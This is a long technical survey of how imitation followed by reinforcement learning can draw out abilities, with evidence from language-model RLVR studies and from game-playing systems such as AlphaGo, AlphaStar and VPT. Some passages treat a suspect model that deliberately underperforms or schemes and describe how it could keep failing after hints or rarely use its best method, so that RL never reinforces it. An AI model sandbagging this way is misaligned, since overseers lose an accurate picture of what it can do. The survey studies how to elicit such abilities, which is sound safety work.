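Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, compared starting RL from partial solutions with a warm start. They collected problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They then either trained the model to imitate these solutions before RL or ran RL from partway through them. Starting partway through reached the same training reward with half the computation, counting the computation used to collect the solutions.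 It also raised the model's single-try score on AIME 2025 from 38.2% to 61.3%.

A partial solution can help a model get some reward without limiting it to the demonstrator's method. On one problem, the partial solutions often mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. RL made that approach less common and favored one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of attempts.

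In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) adjust how much of the solution the model sees for each problem. They show a little more whenever every attempt fails and a little less after a success. If an attempt with a hint beats all the attempts without one, they train the model to produce it without the hint. In a simplified setting where the model starts with a chance p of success, they prove that the expected training time grows at most in proportion to log(1/p) with this help, and at least in proportion to 1/p without it. If p is one in a million, log(1/p) is about 14 and 1/p is a million.

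That proof assumes that a strong enough hint gives the model a decent chance of success, which is reasonable for an honest model. A model that was holding back could keep failing after the hint, since it still writes the rest of the answer. The developers could reveal more of the solution until there was almost nothing left to write, but then they would be demonstrating it themselves. None of these experiments used a model that was failing on purpose.

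### Borrowing the best work of a weaker model

The last reply comes from Stastny and Shlegeris, who propose taking many samples from a trusted model, keeping the best, and training the suspect model to imitate them. A trusted model is usually weaker, but its developers are confident that it isn't scheming. This method doesn't depend on the suspect model's cooperation or on people who can write long reasoning.

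Selecting among a weak model's samples can produce demonstrations much better than its average work. If the trusted model solves a problem 10% of the time, 32 samples will include a correct solution 97% of the time, and a program that checks answers can pick it out. The demonstrations would then include a solution to almost every such problem. They could also include full chains of reasoning, which may be easier for the suspect model to imitate than a half-page human proof.

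Sampling the trusted model k times and using a checker to choose among the solutions raises the level of the demonstrations from the model's average score to its pass@k. This makes the floor much higher on problems the trusted model sometimes solves, provided that the checker picks the correct solutions and the suspect model can imitate them. More sampling produces no correct demonstrations for problems the trusted model never solves.

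## How reinforcement learning climbs above its starting point, and how far

Imitation can give a model enough successes for RL to reinforce. The argument's second premise is that RL then takes the model above the level of the demonstrations. Part of that improvement requires no new behavior, because a model whose attempts vary in quality improves just by making the good ones more often.

### Making good outputs more common

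RL for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. Training then tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}[r(o)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r is the reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, and β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that does this best:

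$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{\pi_0(o)\, \exp(r(o)/\beta)}{Z}$$

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 0.5.

| Score | Old probability | exp(score/0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.4 | 5.2 | 13% |
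| 2 | 25% | 54.6 | 13.6 | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 403.4 | 20.2 | 52% |

The mean score rises from 1.35 to about 2.38. If the old probabilities came from copying demonstrations, the model now scores well above the demonstrators' average without producing anything they didn't, because it does more than half the time what they did one time in twenty.

An output with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its score. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the usual way of computing token probabilities in a language model gives every permitted text a nonzero probability. However, the formula describes where training would end up if it could weigh every output, whereas real training learns only from the outputs it samples. If the example had a fourth output that scored 10 and had a probability of one in a billion, the formula would raise that probability to about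 1.2%, or to almost 100% if β were 0.25. But a run that sampled a few million answers would most likely never produce that output. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that GRPO and similar algorithms only approximate this objective.

Developers can raise the mean score further by weakening the penalty, or by making the improved policy the new starting point and training again. In the three-output example, a second round with the same β would raise the mean from 2.38 to 2.91. The mean could never exceed 3, the best score available.

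### Assembling an answer nobody demonstrated

That limit is less strict than it looks, because a model trained on demonstrations can produce many outputs that appear in none of them. For example, if a task requires ten correct steps and the demonstrators get each step right 70% of the time, with independent errors, they complete the task 0.7^10 = 2.8% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% would raise the completion rate to 60%.

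With twenty such steps, the demonstrators would succeed only 0.08% of the time, and a set of 30 demonstrations would have about a 2% chance of containing a flawless run. A model that only matched them would also succeed 0.08% of the time. If it made 512 attempts per training step, as R1-Zero did, it would produce about one flawless run every two or three training steps. RL reinforces all twenty correct choices in each of those runs. If this raised the model's success rate to 95% per task step, it would complete the whole task 36% of the time, although the demonstrations probably never included a complete success.

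This is still reweighting, since the flawless run had some probability from the start. That run is better than any single demonstration because it combines good steps that were scattered among them. But if every demonstrator failed at one of the twenty steps, the model couldn't get that step by recombining what they did. It would have to find a way to do it by chance or already know how.

### A learner that beats its teacher

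Researchers had a theory of how to improve on a teacher well before reasoning models existed. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) worked on problems such as parsing, where a program decides step by step how the words of a sentence depend on one another. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), learns with help from a teacher, called the "reference policy", which may be a poor one.

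The learner parses part of a sentence, stops at some decision, and tries every available action there. After each action, the teacher or the learner, chosen at random, completes the parse. The learner then trains on how well each action turned out. Because the learner handles the first part, it practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. If a bad teacher always finished the parse, a good action could look poor because the teacher followed it with bad ones. If the learner always finished, the task would become ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder.

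Write L for a policy's average loss, w for the chance that the teacher finishes, and T for the number of decisions. Chang and colleagues prove that

$$w\,\big(L_{\text{learner}} - L_{\text{teacher}}\big) + (1-w)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L_{\text{learner}} - L_t^*\big) \;\le\; T\delta$$

Here L*ₜ is the loss the learner could reach by choosing better at step t and otherwise carrying on as before, and δ measures how far the learner falls short on the individual training decisions. The sum can't be negative, so if δ is small, the learner can't be much worse than its teacher. If δ is small and the learner only matches the teacher, the sum must also be small, so changing any single step would help little. Large single-step improvements can remain only if the learner already beats the teacher by a lot.

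The proof assumes nothing about the teacher's quality. The algorithm requires that the learner can try several actions from the same point, and that the teacher can continue from any point the learner reaches. Keeping δ low also requires an underlying learning method that does about as well over time as the best fixed rule, and even then δ may not shrink to zero.

Chang and colleagues compared three teachers in their parsing experiment. The worst teacher made an arbitrary legal choice at every step. The table shows the share of words that the learner attached correctly when it always began the parse itself.

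| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Teacher or learner finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7% | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| Suboptimal | 87.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Arbitrary | 75.8% | 89.4% | 87.5% |

With LOLS, a learner trained with the arbitrary teacher scored only about one percentage point lower than one trained with the optimal teacher. The learner didn't need a good teacher because its reward came from scoring its attempts against correct parses in an annotated collection of newspaper sentences, which provided the information the teacher lacked.

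Another of their theorems shows that an algorithm that improves by changing one decision at a time can need on the order of 2^T updates before no single change helps, where T is the number of decisions. For 30 decisions, that is about a billion updates. This is a worst case, and the construction used to prove it doesn't apply to some common ways of scoring. Still, a learner can have an improvement available at every stage and take impractically long to make them all.

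LOLS's teacher is more useful than a fixed set of demonstrations because it can take over in the middle of the learner's attempt. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models. It replaces the random mixing, which causes theoretical problems, with a schedule in which the model learns from the teacher's continuations for a set number of rounds and then switches to RL. This is closer to a warm start, though the teacher is still available during the first stage.

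### How much the starting policy must contain

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what RL costs when good answers are rare at the start. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy exceeds the starting policy on any output:

$$C = \max_{q,\,o} \frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_0(o \mid q)}$$

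In the example with three outputs, C is 52% divided by 5%, or about 10. Informally, C is the number of answers one has to sample before a very good one turns up by chance.

They prove that any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about

$$\min\{C,\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$$

answers, where R_max is the highest possible reward. When the penalty is weak, the second term is enormous, so the coverage coefficient decides the cost. Grading need not be expensive, however. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can learn from a moderate number of scored ones, whatever the value of C, but it still has to generate a great many to find those worth scoring. Common methods that just sample from the current policy can need about C scored answers as well.

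These results are for a simplified setting in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if every layer of a language model except the last were frozen. They also assume that the algorithm can only sample from the model, and that the model can represent the best policy. The basic trade-off probably carries over to real models, though the exact bounds may not.

Under further assumptions, including that the algorithm can return to any point in an answer and continue from there, the work required depends on coverage of each token instead of the whole answer. In the task with twenty steps, the model starts with a 0.08% chance of producing a flawless answer, so C could be as high as 1,250. It starts with a 70% chance of getting each step right, so the coefficient for a step is only about 1.4. This may partly explain why starting RL from partial solutions worked well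 for Qu and colleagues.

A warm start improves coverage even if most of the demonstrations are bad. Chen and colleagues prove this for best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best one. Suppose only 10% of the demonstrated answers are correct, and the imitating model gives far too little probability to 1% of all the demonstrated answers. With a large enough N, best-of-N then falls short of perfect accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. Good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N. Chen and colleagues say the role of coverage in GRPO is less well understood, although researchers generally think RL needs it in some form.

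### Whether RL lets a model solve new problems

The best-known sceptical result about real language models is from Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They studied RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. With one try per problem, RL-trained models beat the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained counterpart when each had 128 tries per problem.

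In one of their own runs, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
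| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, accuracy on a single try nearly tripled, while the share solved in 256 tries (pass@256) fell by about 5 points. On AIME 2024, another RL-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems. The starting model had solved those 19 and four others. The choice of algorithm made little difference, as six RL algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256 on the test problems.

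Yue and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible texts. A pretrained model samples answers that resemble its training text, and an answer that strays far from it is usually nonsense and earns no reward. RL therefore mostly chooses among approaches the model already had. But they found that imitation could broaden the range of approaches. A model trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outscored its starting model at every k.

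### Training for longer

ProRL (2025), a project that included Nvidia researchers, challenged the sceptical view, arguing that RL expands what a model can solve if training continues long enough. The project gave RL a warm start by using a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. To keep the model exploring, the team penalised it for moving away from a reference policy but periodically reset that reference, which let the model move further each time.

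Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, later compared the ProRL models with their starting model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. With 8,192 attempts per question on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3% and the first ProRL model scored 83.3%.

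ProRL kept its lead on a few tasks up to the largest k tested, including another kind of graph colouring. So longer training can produce gains that more sampling from the starting model does not match, at least up to that k. In these tests, however, such gains were much rarer than losses.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a compromise in which early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Some later measurements show the opposite order. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model with RL for 300 steps, its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% before falling to 66.7% by the end. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that after RL, a model could solve some problems it had failed in all 256 initial attempts. Most of these gains came early, and losses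 on other problems then built up until they outweighed the gains.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only an 8% chance of containing a success. Training therefore rarely reinforces the correct approach to that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. Keeping the policy close to the starting model on these problems preserved many of the rare solutions, which suggests that at least some of the narrowing is avoidable.

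### Where RL stays ahead

The most direct evidence for the two-stage remedy comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Given 256 tries per problem, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 problems after imitation alone and 96.3% after RL as well. The RL-trained model solved 88.2% within eight tries, more than the imitation-trained model solved in 256. RL enabled the model to solve 33 additional problems, while it lost the ability to solve one. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL-trained model had few problems left to solve.

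*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds an even clearer exception to the sceptical pattern in models that look up information with tools. The RL-trained agent's lead grew as the number of attempts (k) increased. RL shifted the agent towards existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, rather than teaching it new ones. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it found.

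This fits the arithmetic of combining existing skills. Suppose an agent has to make 100 correct decisions in a row. If it makes each one correctly 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. At 99% per decision, it succeeds 37% of the time. If RL produced this improvement, it would be accurate to say either that it made an existing skill more reliable, judging by single decisions, or that it created a new ability, judging by completed tasks.

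Wu and colleagues also compared imitation with RL, using the same starting model and the same problems. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one try (40.8% against 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 tries (66.9% against 55.2%). With 256 tries, imitation solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while RL solved fewer on four. The order of the two stages therefore looks sensible, because imitation can widen the range of approaches a model tries and RL can then make the best of them reliable.

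### Learning to combine skills

Experiments with artificial tasks show more clearly what RL adds, because researchers control what the model knew beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters. RL on problems that required two functions in a row then taught it to handle pairs it had never seen. The model also got better at longer chains of functions, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

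Yuan and colleagues report that after RL on the single functions, the model became good at them but still couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) finds much the same in mathematics. After RL on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on those skills but did not improve at all on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not prepare a model to combine them.

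Training on fairly simple combinations of problems can be enough to improve a model on longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Compared with RL on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

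The gains are uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 12 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 as (5 + 7) × (3 − 2), which is balanced because each side of the multiplication uses two numbers. With RL, models learned to use familiar parts in new arrangements. They mastered balanced arrangements first and kept struggling with some that nest one operation inside another.

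*Select and Improve* (2026) contains the most useful of these experiments for a warm start. It tested whether the demonstrations have to show skills being combined. The model had learned to solve separate arithmetic problems, and RL then trained it on chains of three to five. RL improved its performance substantially if the demonstrations had included chains of two, but not at all if they had included no chains, even though the model could do each part.

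*Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions through RL. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' RL problems began with only two functions, so the model had a reasonable chance of succeeding by accident. Chains of three to five may have been too hard for a model that had never seen a chain. Either way, a few demonstrations of simple combinations seem an easy precaution, and the model can go on to longer combinations than those demonstrated.

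### What pass@k can show

A starting model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails in all k attempts. If 256 attempts fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1.2%, but it could be 0.1%. Suppose it is 0.1% and RL raises it to 50%. At k = 256, the starting model will fail every attempt 77% of the time, so RL will usually appear to have made a new problem solvable. At k = 8,192, the starting model will almost certainly succeed at least once, so the same improvement will appear only to have made correct solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution.

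Guessing is a serious problem at the largest values of k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would have a 99.97% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Models don't guess every number equally often, but the starting model's 93.3% on AIME 2024 is still weak evidence that it could reason its way to those answers. Wu and colleagues found that RL makes a model's final answers less varied, which would leave it with fewer lucky guesses. Some of the starting model's lead may therefore come from guessing more widely.

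Guessing can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems in an easier set, and for five of the six problems they could judge on AIME 2024. The starting models also overtook the reinforcement-trained models on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a series of tests.

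A small change in the total number of problems solved can also hide larger gains and losses on individual problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math before and after GRPO, with 256 samples per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, RL added 5.4% of the problems and lost 6.3%, a net loss of less than one point. On AIME 2024 it added 10.0% and lost 6.7%. A benchmark that the starting model almost completes also leaves little room for gains, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the sceptical result holds only on tasks where the starting model already does well.

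*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers another reason not to read the result as a permanent limit. Standard RL gets no reward on the problems that most require new reasoning, so training on a fixed mix of problems gives the model no good way to learn to solve them. The paper proposes a curriculum that orders the training problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones.

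Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. They show that RL often does more to make a model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve than to help it solve new ones. They do not show how much RL can improve much larger models with more varied tasks and far more training.

### Why the dispute matters less for a withheld ability

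If RL only makes a model's existing successes more common, that is disappointing when the aim is to teach it something new, but sufficient when the aim is to bring out an ability it already has. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues trained could solve 69% of the test problems in 256 tries but only 10% in one. Even if RL added no problems to that 69%, it had plenty of room to raise the single-try success rate.

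The evidence of narrowing is more worrying for elicitation than the lack of expansion. An ordinary model's rare successes turn up at random, but a model that is holding back can use its best method far less often than it would by chance. Suppose that once in 5,000 attempts it uses a method that always works, and otherwise uses one that works 40% of the time. Only about one in 300 groups of 16 attempts will include the better method.

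Meanwhile, RL makes the ordinary method more reliable, which weakens the incentive to switch to the better one. By the GRPO formula, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.2 when 40% of the group is correct, but only 0.5 when 80% is. The better method still earns a large advantage on problems where the ordinary one fails, if the model ever tries it there. If demonstrations make the better method or its component steps common from the start, RL has a chance to reinforce it before the ordinary method becomes dominant.

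## Game-playing systems that began with human games

The best-known support for the second premise, that RL can improve a model beyond the level of its demonstrations, comes from games. Games score every attempt exactly, and people and programs are often rated on the same scale, so researchers can measure how far a program has moved from the players it copied. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind built several such programs from 2016 onwards. Some became much better than the players they copied, but the improvement didn't always come from RL.

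### AlphaGo

A player of the board game Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Its demonstrations came from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online Go server. A neural network trained on 28.4 million positions from these games learned to predict the human player's move, and it was right in 57% of positions it had not seen.

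RL then started from a copy of this network. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This stage took one day and 1.28 million games, while the imitation stage had taken three weeks. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.

An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 240 points on the Elo rating scale, where one amateur dan is roughly 230 points. The imitation network was rated 1,517, which puts the RL network at about 1,760. Two commercial programs that had reached 6 dan on the same server were rated about 1,900. These ranks are approximate, but the RL network by itself was probably still weaker than the people whose games the imitation network had learned from.

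Search helped AlphaGo surpass the human play it learned from. Before each move, it explores many possible continuations. It judges the positions it reaches by quickly playing the game out to the end and by using a "value network", which estimates who will win. Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program with different parts removed.

| Search with quick playouts | Imitation network | Value network | Elo rating |
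|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 1,517 |
| Yes | No | No | 1,457 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,077 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |

Search added about 900 points to the imitation network before RL contributed anything. The value network added another 474. RL entered the finished program through this network, which learned from 30 million games that the RL network played against itself. A value network based on the imitation network's play worked less well, but the paper gives no figure for the difference, so RL's share of the 474 points could be much smaller. A version running on many machines reached 3,140 points and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

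The finished program didn't use the RL network to suggest moves. The imitation network did this job better, although it was the weaker player. When the search decides which move to examine next, it gives each move a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{P}{1+N}$$

where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. At the start, a move with a probability of 10% gets 100 times the bonus of a move with 0.1%. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players consider a range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. If so, the RL network would have steered the search away from good alternatives. This resembles what Yue and colleagues later found in language models, where RL improved the first attempt but reduced what the model could solve in many attempts.

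### AlphaStar with and without human data

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only what their own units can see. There are about 10^26 possible actions at every step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar was trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

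After imitation, AlphaStar's average rating was 3,699, above 84% of human players but near the bottom of the group it had copied, who were all rated above 3,500. After 44 days of RL, its ratings with the game's three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of players. By then it was clearly better than the average demonstrator, but not clearly better than the best ones, who were rated above 6,200, a level it exceeded with only one race.

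Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller versions that used the human games in different ways. The ratings for these versions are on a separate scale, on which a program that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (RL from scratch) | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
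| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was much weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. The "elite" computer opponent scored 603, and DeepMind (2019) put it at about the level of a human player in the gold league, the third of seven.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the failure with an example. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it then builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it does worse than before, so RL discourages it from building them. To discover that aircraft are useful, the agent would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance.

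Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation agent, with no further use of human data, added surprisingly little: 84 Elo points, or winning about 62% of games against the imitation agent. Most of the improvement came from continuing to use the human data during reinforcement learning. A penalty kept the agent close to human play. Extra rewards encouraged it to follow build orders sampled from human games, so it continued to practise strategies it might otherwise have dropped.

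These smaller runs used one map and one race, with limited training. With that little training, agents played competently if they learned from human data and very badly if they didn't. The runs don't prove that RL could never learn StarCraft from scratch.

### A few minutes of human play on Atari

AlphaGo and AlphaStar had very large collections of human games. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) tested how much a learner could gain from very few. One person played each of 42 Atari video games between three and twelve times. The learner estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. It first trains only on the recorded play, which pushes its estimate for the person's action above those for the alternatives. It then plays for itself, but the recordings stay permanently in its training data.

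The learner beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. Hester and colleagues also ran a similar learner with no demonstrations, and it beat the best demonstration in 11 of the same 14 games, so the 14 wins are only limited evidence for the two stages. The table shows average scores in six games chosen to illustrate the different outcomes.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation alone | RL alone | Demonstrations and RL |
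|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| James Bond | 650 | 262 | 640 | 2,095 |
| Breakout | 79 | 3.5 | 275 | 308 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |

Hero and James Bond are the clearest cases in which the learner needed both demonstrations and RL to surpass the demonstrator. In Breakout, RL would have surpassed the demonstrator without demonstrations. In Private Eye, RL added nothing to the score the learner got from the demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two stages together scored far higher than either one alone, but only about a seventh as high as the worst demonstration.

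The most dependable benefit of the demonstrations was faster early learning. The learner with demonstrations was ahead during the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the one without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. By the end, though, the learner without demonstrations had the higher average score in 22 games, often by a small margin.

A learner can also beat the demonstrator's score without playing the same game better. In Road Runner, the learner scored 50,200 and the best demonstration scored 20,200, but programs usually find a way to exploit that game's scoring that looks nothing like human play.

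### Minecraft from online videos

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and make tools from them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had an agent try to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The task requires a long sequence of steps, from chopping wood to smelting iron and mining diamonds, and usually takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and received a reward for each new item in the sequence.

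For demonstrations, Baker and colleagues collected about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the team paid people to play while software logged their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a second model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That model labelled the online videos, and the agent learned to imitate the labelled play.

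Imitation alone produced a weak player. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it never progressed to tools. The team then ran RL from several starting points.

| Starting point | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and no reliable collection of wood |
| Imitation of all the videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
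| Further imitation of early-game videos | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |
| The same, without a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | Stalled at wood, sticks and crafting tables |

Training from random weights failed because a player must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect a single piece of wood. Baker and colleagues put the chance of a random policy doing this at 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

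The best agent surpassed people on most of the sequence. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, compared with 57% for people given the same goal, and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 15%. But it fell well short of them at the last step, making the diamond pickaxe, which people managed in 12% of attempts.

The agent that imitated all the videos had seen people smelt iron, but it did not learn to do so through RL. Baker and colleagues think it was so unlikely to try smelting iron that RL had nothing to reinforce. Further imitation of early-game videos taught it no new behaviours that they could see and only made it better at things it already did. Yet when RL started from this improved agent, it learned to get diamonds. A modest difference after imitation can therefore become a very large one after RL.

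The agent without the penalty failed because of forgetting. The ability to use a wooden pickaxe earns no reward until the agent can reliably make one. While RL improves the early steps, its updates can weaken the later skills before the agent can benefit from them. As with AlphaStar, imitation had to keep influencing the policy after the imitation stage ended.

*GROOT* (2023), which describes a different Minecraft agent, reports that the final agent had lost most abilities unrelated to finding diamonds after RL. The imitation version was better at tasks that involved exploring. A similar loss of breadth may explain why AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation network than with the RL network. Developers who want to know everything a model can do would be wise to keep a copy from before RL and test both versions.

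### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, at which Hester and colleagues' learner failed, requires long sequences of exact movements before the player scores. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) overcame this difficulty with one recorded game and no imitation training.

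In "Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration", the agent starts just before the end of a recorded human game, where it may need only one jump to reach a reward. When at least 20% of its attempts from that point match or beat the recorded score, training moves the start a little earlier, until the agent plays the whole game from the beginning. If a reward requires N correct actions in a row and each action has two options, random exploration takes on the order of 2^N steps, while working backwards takes on the order of N². For N = 30, that is about a billion steps compared with 900.

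The demonstration scored 71,500 and the agent scored 74,500. Much of its play followed the recording, but it picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after some time, a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen had not known about. They rewarded the agent only for its score, so it could depart from the recorded moves when it found better ones.

The result is narrower than the score suggests. The game is deterministic, and when the researchers made the agent randomly repeat a quarter of its actions, its average score fell to 10,000. They had the resources for only one full run, and the method worked much less well on some other Atari games. Their demonstration came from novices who used a tool to rewind the game and correct mistakes. Expert players score more than ten times as much without such a tool.

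The method is closer to the partial solutions Qu and colleagues used in mathematics than to a warm start. It requires developers to be able to reset the environment to any point, which is easy for an Atari game but impossible for many real tasks.

### The case against human games

AlphaGo Zero is the main reason to doubt that demonstrations are necessary. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it from random play, with only the rules of Go (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). For each move, a search of 1,600 simulations produced better choices than the network would have made alone. They then trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

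After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games.

Human play may mislead a program. Silver and colleagues trained the same type of network as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it within AlphaGo Zero's first day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later favored variations that people had not known. A program that begins with the human sequences and is penalized for leaving them might never try these variations.

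AlphaStar provides some evidence of this effect. Its interface allowed some actions that are harder for people, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these advantages, and they attribute this to its training on human play. They welcomed the result because they wanted a fair contest with people, but it would be a drawback for someone trying to find the limit of a model's ability.

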